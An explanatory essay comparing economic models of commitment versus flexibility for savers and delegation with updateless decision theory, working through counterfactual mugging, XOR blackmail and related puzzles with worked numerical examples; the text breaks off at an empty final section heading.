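# What economic models of commitment and flexibility can and cannot say about updateless agents

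## Binding a later self and following a policy: the two theories

Anyone who acts over time has to decide how much of their later conduct to fix in advance. Fixing it early guards against a change of heart but keeps the person from acting on what they learn in the meantime. Economists have studied this choice since the 1950s, mostly for consumers who save and spend over many years, and have a theory of when people should restrict their own future options. Around 2009, decision theorists interested in artificial agents arrived at what looks like the same choice by a different route. Their proposal, updateless decision theory, describes an agent that keeps to the plan that looked best before it saw its evidence.

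### A snack chosen a week ahead

Dutch researchers asked people whether they would pick an apple, a banana, a candy bar or a molasses waffle as a snack. About half named one of the fruits. When the researchers brought out the snacks a week later, 27% switched to the candy bar or the waffle, according to Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008), a press summary of the study. Economists call this sort of reversal time inconsistency, or dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the choice a person would lock in beforehand differs from the one they make when the time comes to choose.

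Lotito's review of the field, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the problem of time inconsistency to the economist Robert Strotz in 1956 and excludes changes of plan that come from new information. Suppose someone picks the apple, then misses lunch on the day and takes the waffle because they are far hungrier than they had expected. Their earlier self might well approve. Someone who is exactly as hungry as they had expected, but takes the waffle because it is there on the table, is time-inconsistent. The Dutch figures cannot distinguish between these two kinds of switch. Hunger can also affect the earlier choice. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had people choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead and found that their appetite at the moment of choosing affected what they picked.

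Lotito borrows an example from the economist Peter Hammond to show how an agent can respond to a reversal of this kind. A person is thinking of trying an addictive drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, and would least like to become an addict, with never starting in between. Once addicted, they will prefer to continue. A myopic agent starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not stop, so it never starts. A resolute agent, a type that the philosopher Edward McClennen worked out in 1990, starts and then stops because that was its plan, even though it now prefers to continue.

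The economics of commitment gives the sophisticated agent tools to constrain its later choices. It treats the person as two parties, an earlier self and a later self, much like an employer and an employee. The later self knows more, since it has seen how hungry it is or what the month's bills came to. It also has a bias, which is the gap between what it would choose and what the earlier self would want it to choose in the same circumstances. The earlier self controls the later self's discretion, the set of options it leaves open. In the snack example, it could order the apple now, leave all four snacks available, or rule out the candy bar and the waffle and let the later self choose between the fruits. To enforce a restriction, it needs a commitment device that removes later options, such as a contract, a law, or a savings account with a withdrawal penalty.

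In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask which of the affordable combinations of saving and spending a person should leave open to their later self. A larger set of options lets the later self act on what it learns about its own needs, but also exposes it to more temptation. The intuition behind their formal model, which the next section describes, is that discretion is worth more when the later self's information is more valuable and its bias is weaker.

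### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a puzzle posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagined Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what anyone would do and acts on those predictions. The prize was $10,000, but the puzzle works the same way with a smaller one.

Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

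0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450,

and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. Now the coin lands heads. Paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, and no act can bring back the $1,000. An updating agent, which chooses each act by its current probabilities, refuses. Yet the same agent, asked a minute before the toss, would gladly have signed a contract to pay. Nesov describes such a contract, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 to a third party if it turns Omega down. He then rules it out, because the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed.

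This is time inconsistency without temptation. The agent likes money just as much after the toss as before. It has learned that the coin landed heads, but its plan already specified what to do in that case. The only difference is that it now leaves tails out of its calculation.

People disagree about whether the agent should pay. Some would pay, arguing that anyone who wants to be the kind of agent that pays on heads has to do so when the coin lands heads. Others would refuse because the other branch never happened and the $100 loss is real. Nesov ended his post by asking readers whether paying counts as winning.

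One objection in the comments challenges the arithmetic by introducing a rival being, "No-mega", that rewards exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. If No-mega also pays $1,000, and the agent has probability *p* of meeting it instead of Omega, then the policy of paying is worth $450 × (1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth $1,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%, which is the threshold one commenter worked out for stakes in this ratio. A defender of paying can reply that No-mega is far less likely than that, especially once Omega has turned up. But the case for paying then depends on particular starting probabilities, and the agent needs a source for them.

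The same structure can arise without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to the mugging. Alice sees whether her card is high or low and may show it to her opponent. If the card is low, she would do better to show it. But if she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high. To keep a high card secret, she has to accept a small loss when her card is low.

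### Choosing a policy instead of an act

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), Wei Dai, a regular participant on LessWrong, proposed a way of deciding under which an agent pays Omega without any contract. Dai asked the reader to take the position of a decision algorithm, a program that knows its own source code, receives all its memories and sensory data as input, and must return an output. The program should consider what follows if it returns one output for this input instead of another, wherever in the world anything runs it or computes the same answer. In the mugging, that happens in two places: when Omega asks for money after heads, and when Omega makes its prediction after tails. Returning "pay" loses $100 in the first and gains $1,000 in the second, and the program weighs both by the probabilities it started with. It never sets the probability of tails to zero and rescales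 the rest, as ordinary Bayesian updating requires. The theory is called "updateless" because it omits this step, although Dai's post did not yet use the word, according to *Timeline of decision theory*.

Dai's first version still chose one output at a time, for the input it actually received. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong encyclopedia entry by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, gives an example of how this can fail. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it $10 or $20, but the agent gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other face would have answered differently. If the agent expects its simulated counterpart to say $10, then saying $10 looks best whichever face it sees, so it can end up with $10 when it could have had $20. Dai fixed this by having the agent choose its answers to both faces together. Saying $20 on both is worth $20, saying $10 on both is worth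 $10, and giving different answers is worth nothing.

An updateless agent chooses a policy, a complete rule specifying what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that is best by its prior, the probabilities it assigned before making those observations, and then does what the policy prescribes for what it has seen. In symbols, after an observation *o* an updating agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility E[U | *o*, *a*]. An updateless agent picks the policy π with the highest E[U | π] and then performs π(*o*). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace Dai's idea back to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for deciding by overall policy.

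Choosing a whole policy is not enough to make an agent updateless. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which compares decision theories by drawing the rule an agent follows as a separate node in a causal diagram, points out that the agent must also stop conditioning on what it has observed. In the mugging, suppose an agent that has seen heads compares whole policies using its current probabilities. Tails now has probability zero, so "pay on heads" scores −$100, "refuse on heads" scores zero, and the agent refuses.

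Despite the name, an updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of balls drawn one by one from an urn with five red and five white. The policy with the highest expected score under the prior is to name the current share of red balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. A Bayesian would do the same. More generally, updateless and updating agents act alike when the payoff after each observation depends only on the act taken after that observation. The prior value of a policy is then a sum with one term per observation. The updateless agent maximizes every term, and the updating agent maximizes the term for the observation it has made. The two act differently in the mugging because the act taken on heads also affects the payoff on tails.

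Soares and Fallenstein go further and hold that where the two methods differ, agents that select policies outperform agents that condition on what they observe. Whatever an updating agent does is a policy, so the best policy can do no worse. But "outperform" here means doing better on average over all the cases in the prior. An agent that selects policies and faces Omega after heads ends up $100 poorer than an updating agent in the same position, so accepting the argument means agreeing to judge agents by their average results over the prior.

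### When the coin is a digit of pi

So far the agent has learned by observing, but it can also learn by reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons an observer might not know what a computer will output. The input may have been a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, which no amount of reasoning will reveal. Or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, and the observer has not done the calculation. Logical uncertainty is the second kind, uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed.

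Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit of pi. Every mathematical truth follows from any other statement, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of each true claim about pi as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues partly solve this problem with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and refines them as it computes. For a distant digit that it has no efficient way to guess, it learns to give each value a probability of about 10%. It is therefore reasonable to believe that such a digit is equally likely to be odd or even. The algorithm does not make decisions, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, so it does not determine how an agent should act on that belief.

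Six months after his original post, Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaced the coin with a digit of pi. For example, if the trillionth digit is even, Omega asks for $100, and if it is odd, Omega pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. The game is unfair if Omega picked the digit because it knew the answer. An agent that has not computed the digit values a policy of paying at $450, as with the coin, but an agent that has computed it and found it even sees only a loss of $100.

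Dai was not persuaded that the two cases match. In the comments he asked whether Nesov would still pay if the digit were replaced by the number 0, and how anyone could compute what an agent would do if 0 were odd. He concluded that there is no objective answer, and that Omega's result will depend on how Omega works. He thought the problem goes away if Omega asks only what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can find that out by running the agent on that message.

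Even in this cleaner version, the pi case lacks the clear before and after of a coin toss. Nothing happens in the world, and the agent goes from ignorance to knowledge just by continuing its calculation. It could fix its policy after a second's thought or after a year's. An agent's selection stage is the amount of thinking it has done when it fixes its policy. An agent at a very early stage has computed no digits and can still gain from every bet of this kind, but it has also worked out very little about anything else, including which policies are good.

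### Where the two theories meet

The resemblance to the economists' problem is plain, and writers on updateless agents have noticed it. abramdemski and JoshuaFox begin their entry with people who hit the snooze button, and bring in Omega only afterwards. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this whole family of theories as a way of cooperating with one's past self. Set side by side, the parts seem to match:

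| In the economics of commitment | For an updateless agent |
|---|---|
| Earlier self | The agent at its selection stage |
| Later self | The agent after observing and thinking more |
| What the later self has learned | Observations, and the results of further computation |
| Discretion | Whatever the agent leaves undecided when it fixes its policy |
| Commitment device | None; the agent keeps to the policy because of how it decides |
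| Bias | Unclear: in the mugging, both selves want the same things |

If the two theories matched exactly, the economists' advice would apply directly to policies: an agent should fix its policy late when it would learn a lot from further thought, and early when its later self would stray far from what is best under its prior. The question is which of the economic results still hold when an agent is deciding when to choose a policy.

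There are reasons to doubt the comparison, both in what an agent loses by committing and in what it gains. The economist's earlier self restricts options because it cannot spell out what the later self should do in every circumstance. A policy is a complete set of such instructions, so it is not obvious that an agent loses any information by fixing one early, as long as it can foresee every situation, a condition that *Embedded Agency* attaches to the theory. A saver with a locked account gains because the lock changes what she later does, while the agent in the mugging gains in a branch where nobody asks it for anything, because of what Omega expects it to do if asked.

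## The economic result: bias against information

A locked savings account helps someone who would otherwise overspend and hurts someone whose boiler breaks. The saver in the model of Amador and colleagues may turn out to be either. They divide a sum *y* between spending now, *c*, and spending later, *k*. The interest rate is zero, so the budget set, meaning the pairs they can afford, is every pair with *c* + *k* ≤ *y*. Before choosing, the saver experiences a taste shock θ, which measures how much current spending matters this time. A broken boiler means a high θ. The earlier self knows only the distribution F that θ comes from, scaled so that the average shock is 1. The later self sees θ, and nobody else can check it.

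The two selves value spending as follows:

- later self: θU(*c*) + βW(*k*)
- earlier self: E[θU(*c*) + W(*k*)], an average over the possible shocks

U and W both rise with spending, but each additional unit adds less. The selves agree about θ, so if the boiler breaks, both want to spend more. They disagree only about β, a number between 0 and 1. A later self with β = 0.8 gives the future four fifths of the weight the earlier self does. Amador and colleagues treat 1 − β, the source of the later self's bias, as the strength of temptation.

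Before the shock arrives, the earlier self chooses which pairs to leave open. It cannot insure itself by moving money from calm months to months with a broken boiler. Amador and colleagues leave insurance out so that they can study commitment by itself.

Some versions of the problem are easy. If β is 1, the selves never disagree and the earlier self should leave every option open. If θ never varies, the later self learns nothing useful and the earlier self should allow only its own favourite pair, as in older models of temptation. If an outsider could verify θ, the earlier self could sign a contract that fixes spending for each value of θ and get what it wants however strong the temptation. The earlier self has to trade commitment against flexibility only because the later self alone knows θ.

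### Why the neediest savers all get the same bundle

Economists call a later self with a particular θ a "type". Dividing a type's utility by β gives (θ/β)U(*c*) + W(*k*), so that type ranks its options exactly as the earlier self would if the shock were θ/β. With β = 0.8, a later self with a shock of 1 chooses as the earlier self would with a shock of 1.25.

Suppose shocks range from 0.5 to 1.5. A later self with a shock of 1.4 behaves as though the shock were 1.4/0.8 = 1.75, which is outside that range. The same is true of every type above 1.2, since 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. These types want to spend more than the earlier self would want under any possible shock. Letting them spend more as θ rises only adds to the overspending, so the earlier self does better to give them all the same pair.

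Amador and colleagues prove that this bunching should start even lower. The threshold θₚ, when it falls inside the range of shocks, satisfies

θₚ/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ].

The left side is the shock the threshold type acts as if it had. The right side is the average true shock among types at or above the threshold. When the two sides are equal, the pair the threshold type picks freely is also the pair the earlier self would pick if it knew only that the shock was at least θₚ.

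For example, suppose a saver's shocks are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, with β = 0.8 and logarithmic U and W. The average shock above θₚ is (θₚ + 1.5)/2, which gives θₚ = 1. Without a rule, the later self spends a share θ/(θ + 0.8) of its money, while the earlier self wants it to spend θ/(θ + 1). At the threshold the later self spends 55.6%, so the best rule is to save at least 44.4%, which binds for half of all shocks.

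| Shock θ | Earlier self wants to spend | Later self would spend if free | Spending under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 1.25 | 55.6% | 61.0% | 55.6% |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% |

The rule does not reduce overspending in calm months, and it makes the saver with the worst emergency spend less than even the earlier self would like. The minimum is right on average for the types it constrains, and exactly right only for the type at 1.25. If temptation grows and β falls to 0.7, the minimum rises to 46.4% and binds for 69% of shocks. At β = 0.5 or below, the earlier self should give every type the same half-and-half split. Amador and colleagues prove in general that stronger temptation raises the minimum.

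A saver can commit to a minimum level of saving by putting that amount in an illiquid account that pays the same interest but stays shut until the second period. The amount to lock away depends on risk aversion as well as temptation. Ferraz and Mantilla Ribero (2024), in *How risk aversion shapes the trade-off between commitment and flexibility*, study a saver who also wants to protect their more distant future self against income shocks, and find that a more risk-averse saver buys more illiquid assets.

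Amador and colleagues also consider savers who can resist temptation, but only with effort. Such a person may leave the candy bar alone and still have a worse afternoon because it was on the table. Removing options then has a second benefit, because it spares the later self the effort of resisting even when that self would have made the same choice anyway.

### When a minimum is enough

Below the threshold, the invented saver's later self chooses freely. Whether that is best depends on the shape of F. Write *f* for the density of the shocks, which measures how common each value is. Amador and colleagues show that a minimum-savings rule alone is optimal if and only if the function

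G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ)

increases all the way up to θₚ. For a smooth density, this is the same as requiring that

θ*f*′(θ)/*f*(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

The left side is the percentage change in the density when the shock θ rises by 1%. With β = 0.8 the bound is −6, so the density can fall by up to about 6% for each 1% rise in θ. With β = 0.5 the bound is −3. Uniformly distributed shocks always satisfy the condition, and nearly every distribution does when temptation is weak.

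The steepness matters because the earlier self could also remove a range from the middle of the menu. Suppose it forbids spending between 45% and 50% but allows amounts on either side. Types that would have chosen an amount in this gap now move to one of its edges. The earlier self likes it when they move down and spend less, but not when they move up and spend more. If the density falls steeply, most of the affected types are near the lower edge and move down, so the gap is worth having. The condition on G excludes distributions this steep.

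Amador and colleagues assume that shocks have an upper limit. A footnote drops that assumption and shows how much the best policy depends on the shock distribution F. In a Pareto distribution, the probability that a shock exceeds *t* times its minimum is *t*^(−α), so a larger α means fewer extreme shocks. The earlier self should give every type the same pair if α is at least 1/(1 − β), and leave the whole budget set open if α is smaller. With β = 0.8, the switch comes at α = 5. A saver with α = 5.1 should commit completely and a saver with α = 4.9 should not commit at all, although their chances of a shock more than double the minimum are 2.9% and 3.3%, which are too close to distinguish using a lifetime of monthly records.

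A mistake that close to the switch does little harm, since full commitment and full flexibility are equally good at exactly α = 5. A saver who believes α is 8 when it is really 3 loses more, and the model has no safeguard against this, because the earlier self works out its rule from F and never doubts F. Amador and colleagues say that if F describes how often each shock occurs, an observer who knew the saver's utility functions and β could recover F from how the saver spends when nothing restricts them. If F also reflects how intensely the saver feels each shock, someone has to ask the saver in advance, which Amador and colleagues expect to be harder.

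### Penalties for breaking the rule

Early versions of the result included two further claims about money burning, which means offering the later self a pair that costs less than the whole budget, so that some of the money is lost. Amador and colleagues claimed that money burning is never necessary when only two shocks are possible, and that with a continuous range of shocks the highest types' pair always uses the full budget. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that neither claim holds in general.

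An invented example of a saver with £4,000 shows how a penalty can help. Let *c* be spending and *k* be saving, both in thousands of pounds. The earlier self values a pair at 2√*c* + *k* in a normal month, which happens 90% of the time, and at 5√*c* + *k* in an emergency. It would like to spend 1 and save 3 in a normal month, and spend all 4 in an emergency. The later self gives *k* only half the weight. In either kind of month, it picks the pair with the most spending among those that use all the money, so the earlier self gains nothing by offering more than one such pair. The best single pair is to spend about 1.32 and save the rest, which the earlier self values at 5.32 on average.

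Now suppose the earlier self lets the later self either spend 1 and save 3, or spend 3.06 and forfeit the remaining 0.94. In a normal month the two options are worth the same to the later self, and a slightly larger penalty makes it prefer to save. In an emergency it pays the penalty and spends. This menu is worth about 5.38, compared with 5.50 if an outsider could verify emergencies. The penalty is worthwhile because the later self pays it in only one month in ten. If emergencies happened more than a third of the time, the single pair would be better than this menu.

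Real accounts often work this way. Ambrus and Egorov's *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* cites the penalties for early withdrawals from time deposits and retirement accounts. Many people withdraw early and pay the penalty, and evidence suggests that a sudden need for cash is a major reason.

The correction does not affect the case for bunching. The earlier self can always remove the pairs meant for types above the threshold and let those types take the threshold type's pair instead, and this never makes the earlier self worse off. Ambrus and Egorov did not correct the result that a minimum alone is optimal when G increases, only two others.

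### The same problem with simpler numbers

Economists had studied this conflict inside organizations since 1977, when Bengt Holmström asked how much freedom a boss should give a better-informed subordinate with different aims. He continued this work in *On The Theory of Delegation*. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) treats the savings model as one application of this framework, along with tariff caps, fiscal rules and the regulation of firms.

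*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes Holmström's benchmark case, which can be solved by hand. The shock *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The earlier self wants the action *a* to equal *s*, and its loss is (*a* − *s*)². The later self sees *s* and wants the action to be *s* + *b*, where *b* is its bias.

With full discretion, the later self chooses *s* + *b*, and the earlier self loses *b*² every time. With no discretion, the best fixed action is the average shock, 1/2, and the expected loss is the variance of *s*, which is 1/12. Full discretion is better if *b* is below about 0.289.

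The earlier self can also set a cap *m* and allow any action up to it. The later self then chooses *s* + *b* when the shock is below *m* − *b*, and chooses *m* otherwise. The expected loss has one part for each case:

*b*²(*m* − *b*) + ∫ (*m* − *s*)² d*s*, with *s* running from *m* − *b* to 1

= *b*²(*m* − *b*) + *b*³/3 + (1 − *m*)³/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this at the rate *b*² − (1 − *m*)², which is zero when *m* = 1 − *b*. Putting that value back in gives a loss of

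*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + (2/3)*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

This formula holds for *b* up to 1/2. At *b* = 1/2, the cap is 1/2, the later self always chooses it, and the loss is 1/12, the same as for a fixed action. For any larger bias, the earlier self can do no better than fix the action at 1/2.

| Bias *b* | Loss with full discretion | Loss with action fixed at 1/2 | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
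| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At *b* = 0.3, fixing the action is slightly better than leaving it completely free, but the cap cuts the loss by about a third compared with either. The cap binds for shocks above 0.4, which average 0.7, so it is again the right action on average for the cases it constrains. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, derive the same condition for a wider class of distributions. They credit Holmström with proving that an interval of permitted actions is optimal in the uniform case, so the earlier self cannot gain by also forbidding some actions below the cap.

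Information is worth more when the shocks are more spread out. If the shock is uniform over an interval of width *w* instead of width 1, the best cap is *b* below the top of the interval and binds for a fraction 2*b*/*w* of shocks. With *b* = 0.3, doubling the width from 1 to 2 reduces that fraction from 60% to 30%. The loss from fixing the action quadruples, to 0.333, while the loss with the best cap rises only from 0.054 to 0.072. How often the later self should be free depends only on the ratio of bias to spread. Amador and colleagues similarly find that, for savers with two possible shocks, the best amount of flexibility depends on the size of the disagreement relative to the spread of shocks.

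Later work has identified when caps and intervals stop being optimal. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that an interval is optimal when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, let the bias vary with the shock. Ball and Gao report that the best menu has only two actions if the bias varies steeply.

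### Exceptions to the rule about bias and information

A smaller bias does not always give the later self more freedom, and better information does not always make the later self more useful. Anesi and Seidmann keep Holmström's losses but allow only a finite number of evenly spaced shocks. In their model, a small increase in bias generally raises every action on the menu instead of shrinking the menu, as long as the bias is large enough that the earlier self cannot get its ideal outcome and small enough that discretion still has some value.

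They also find that for intermediate levels of bias the earlier self would rather have a later self that cannot tell some shocks apart. In the uniform example, let *b* = 0.2 and suppose the later self learns only whether the shock is above or below 1/2. The earlier self permits two actions, 1/4 and 3/4. After a low shock the later self would most like 0.45, which is closer to 1/4, so it picks 1/4. After a high shock it picks 3/4. The expected loss is 1/48, or about 0.021, compared with 0.029 for a fully informed later self under the best cap. Because of its bias, a later self that knew the shock was exactly 0.4 would pick 3/4 from the same menu, although the earlier self would prefer 1/4.

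Ball and Gao model a later self that has to work to learn the shock. A later self with no real choice has no reason to learn, so giving it discretion has the added benefit of encouraging it to do so. The earlier self may even remove the action that the later self would choose if it stayed ignorant, to make staying ignorant less attractive. Under some conditions on the effort that learning takes, the earlier self prefers a slightly biased later self to an unbiased one. The bias makes the two selves favour different actions when uninformed, so the earlier self loses less by removing the later self's favourite.

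### Five results to carry over

These models yield five results that bear on how early an updateless agent should fix its policy:

1. **If the rule can condition on the shock, there is no trade-off.** The earlier self can prescribe its preferred choice for every value of θ, and the strength of temptation no longer matters. This requires a way to enforce the rule that does not rely on the later self's word about θ.
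2. **More bias calls for less discretion, and more valuable information calls for more.** This holds in the standard case, where the later self already knows a continuously varying shock. It can fail when there are only a few possible shocks or when learning takes effort.
3. **The best restriction is often a cap.** A minimum level of saving is a cap on spending. Whether a cap is enough depends on the distribution of shocks, and sometimes a penalty works better than a prohibition.
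4. **The earlier self computes the optimum from a distribution it takes as known.** It has no way to allow for F being wrong, and the models do not ask whose distribution should count.
5. **Commitment works by removing options.** The earlier self gains because the later self chooses differently or no longer has to resist temptation. Nobody else in the model responds to what they expect the saver to do, as the public does when a central bank promises low inflation.

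## What takes the place of bias

An updateless agent has the same utility function before and after it makes an observation. In the savings model of Amador and colleagues, that would mean β is 1 and the earlier self should leave every option open. Yet in counterfactual mugging the earlier and later selves disagree about whether to pay on heads, so their disagreement must come from something other than β.

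### When the two selves agree

Suppose a clinic runs a test that comes back positive for 20% of patients. After a positive test, treatment is worth 8 and waiting is worth 3. After a negative test, treatment is worth 5 and waiting is worth 9. A policy names a choice for each result, and its value by the prior is

0.2 × (value after a positive test) + 0.8 × (value after a negative test).

The choice after a positive test affects only the first part of this sum. The best policy prescribes treatment in that case, because 8 is more than 3 and the 0.2 affects both options equally. A doctor with no policy who waits for the result and then picks the better option makes the same choice.

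The value of a policy splits in this way only if the policy does not affect how likely each observation is, as well as the payoff after an observation *o* depending only on the act taken after *o*. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(*o*) × E[U | *o*, π(*o*)],

and each act appears in only one term. The later self chooses exactly what the earlier self would want, and the bias is zero. Soares and Fallenstein expect this to be common, and say that conditioning on what one has observed is usually the best policy.

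An updateless agent in the clinic has no reason to resist new information. As a follow-up comment on the LessWrong post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out, such an agent may well decide to let a later act depend on later information, if that is the best plan under its prior. The economists' advice for β = 1 also applies here. The agent can fix its policy as early as it likes, and that policy will be to wait for the result and then do what looks best.

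### How one branch affects another

The sum stops splitting when the act prescribed after one observation changes what happens after another. Take an observation *o* and two acts the policy could prescribe for it. Switching from one act to the other changes the prior value of the policy by

P(*o*) × (gain after *o*) + (gain after all other observations),

where the second part weights each gain by its prior probability. This second part is the cross-branch effect of the switch. An updating agent that has seen *o* looks only at the gain after *o*, so it disagrees with its earlier self whenever the cross-branch effect is large enough to change the sign of the total. The cross-branch effect does the job that β does for savers.

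In the mugging, a policy of paying is worth $450, with −$50 coming from heads and $500 from tails, so the cross-branch effect is $500. Dividing this by the probability of heads puts it in the later self's terms, as $1,000 each time the coin lands heads. The earlier self would therefore want its later self to meet any demand below $1,000, while the updating later self would pay nothing, a gap of $1,000.

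This gap depends on the prior. Suppose the coin lands heads 95% of the time. The cross-branch effect falls to 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, or about $53 each time the coin lands heads. The earlier self would then also refuse to pay $100, so the two selves agree. But β, which measures a saver's taste for spending now, does not depend on how likely the boiler was to break.

The two kinds of disagreement also differ in that ignorance removes only the one in the mugging. If Omega asked for a binding answer before showing the agent the coin, an updating agent would agree to pay on heads. A saver with β = 0.8 who never learned their taste shock would act on the average shock of 1. In the earlier logarithmic example, they would still spend 55.6% of their money when the earlier self wants 50%.

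An earlier self can therefore gain by keeping its later self from learning something, even when learning is free. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) gives an example based on Newcomb's problem. One box visibly holds $1,000. A second, closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The experimenters will reveal the contents of the closed box unless the agent pays them $1. An agent that sees inside will take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor will have anticipated this and left the closed box empty. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction will pay the $1, because if it stays ignorant it will take only the closed box and very probably find the $1,000,000.

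### Paying too little and paying too much

In the mugging, the later self gives up less money than the earlier self would want. In other problems it gives up too much, and whether it gives up too little or too much can depend on how it updates. An agent that follows evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news would be if it learned that it will take that act. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. After heads, both agents refuse to pay Omega.

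They differ in a problem called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out whether she would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. The letter explains all this.

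An evidential agent that receives the letter pays. If it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000. If it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. A causal agent refuses, because paying does nothing about termites. Which of them agrees with the earlier self is easiest to see by counting. Imagine 10,000 homeowners, of whom 1% have termites:

| Policy | Homeowners who get the letter | Homeowners who don't |
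|---|---|---|
| Everyone would pay | 9,900, none with termites; each pays $1,000 | 100, all with termites |
| Everyone would refuse | 100, all with termites | 9,900, none with termites |

*Cheating Death in Damascus* points out that how often people have termites does not depend on whether they are willing to pay. A hundred houses have termites either way, so the homeowners who would pay hand over $9.9 million for nothing. The evidential later self compares the two entries in the middle column, where paying looks better by $999,000, but leaves out the last column, where a willingness to pay means that every house without a letter has termites. Averaged over all 10,000 homeowners, paying improves the middle column by $9,010 and worsens the last column by $10,000. The cross-branch effect of paying is therefore −$10,000, compared with +$500 in the mugging.

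Paying costs more in Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version. An artificial agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. A policy of paying costs the agent $99.6 million on average and does not make the scandal less likely.

Causal agents can overpay too. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, counterfactual blackmail, a researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. The researcher predicts the agent perfectly and releases the virus only if the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An agent whose policy is to refuse never sees the virus. The policy therefore changes how likely the observation is,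 which violates the second of the two conditions for the sum to split.

That condition also fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) analyzes. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the small box after seeing the large one full. Under the prior, leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000 and taking it about $11,000. But an agent that sees the full box and updates takes both boxes, since that gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

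These cases are easier to compare if the sum the agent has to give up can vary while everything else stays the same:

| Problem | How the later self judges acts | Most the later self would give up | Most the earlier self would want it to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Causally or evidentially | $0 | $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes | Causally or evidentially | $0 | About $990,000 |
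| XOR blackmail | Evidentially | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| XOR blackmail | Causally | $0 | $0 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | Causally | $150 million | $0 |

A causal later self pays too little in the mugging, too much in counterfactual blackmail, and the right amount in XOR blackmail. An updateless agent doesn't need a separate rule for each problem. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post about choosing policies with an early, rough set of probabilities, finds that one procedure pays in the mugging and refuses in XOR blackmail, because in XOR blackmail the probability of disaster is the same whether the policy is to pay or refuse.

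An evidential later self can also disagree with its earlier self when there is no outside predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a prisoner whose captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture him. A light then flashes twice, and each flash is red 90% of the time if he faces torture and 10% if he doesn't. His captors wipe his memory between flashes, and whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red as well. An evidential agent pays because this makes a red light weaker evidence of torture, even though it cannot change the result of the toss. His earlier self would not want to pay for a less informative light. The example depends on a disputed view of how someone who has lost track of time should update, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on a rival view the prisoner would have no reason to pay.

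### When a cap would still be best

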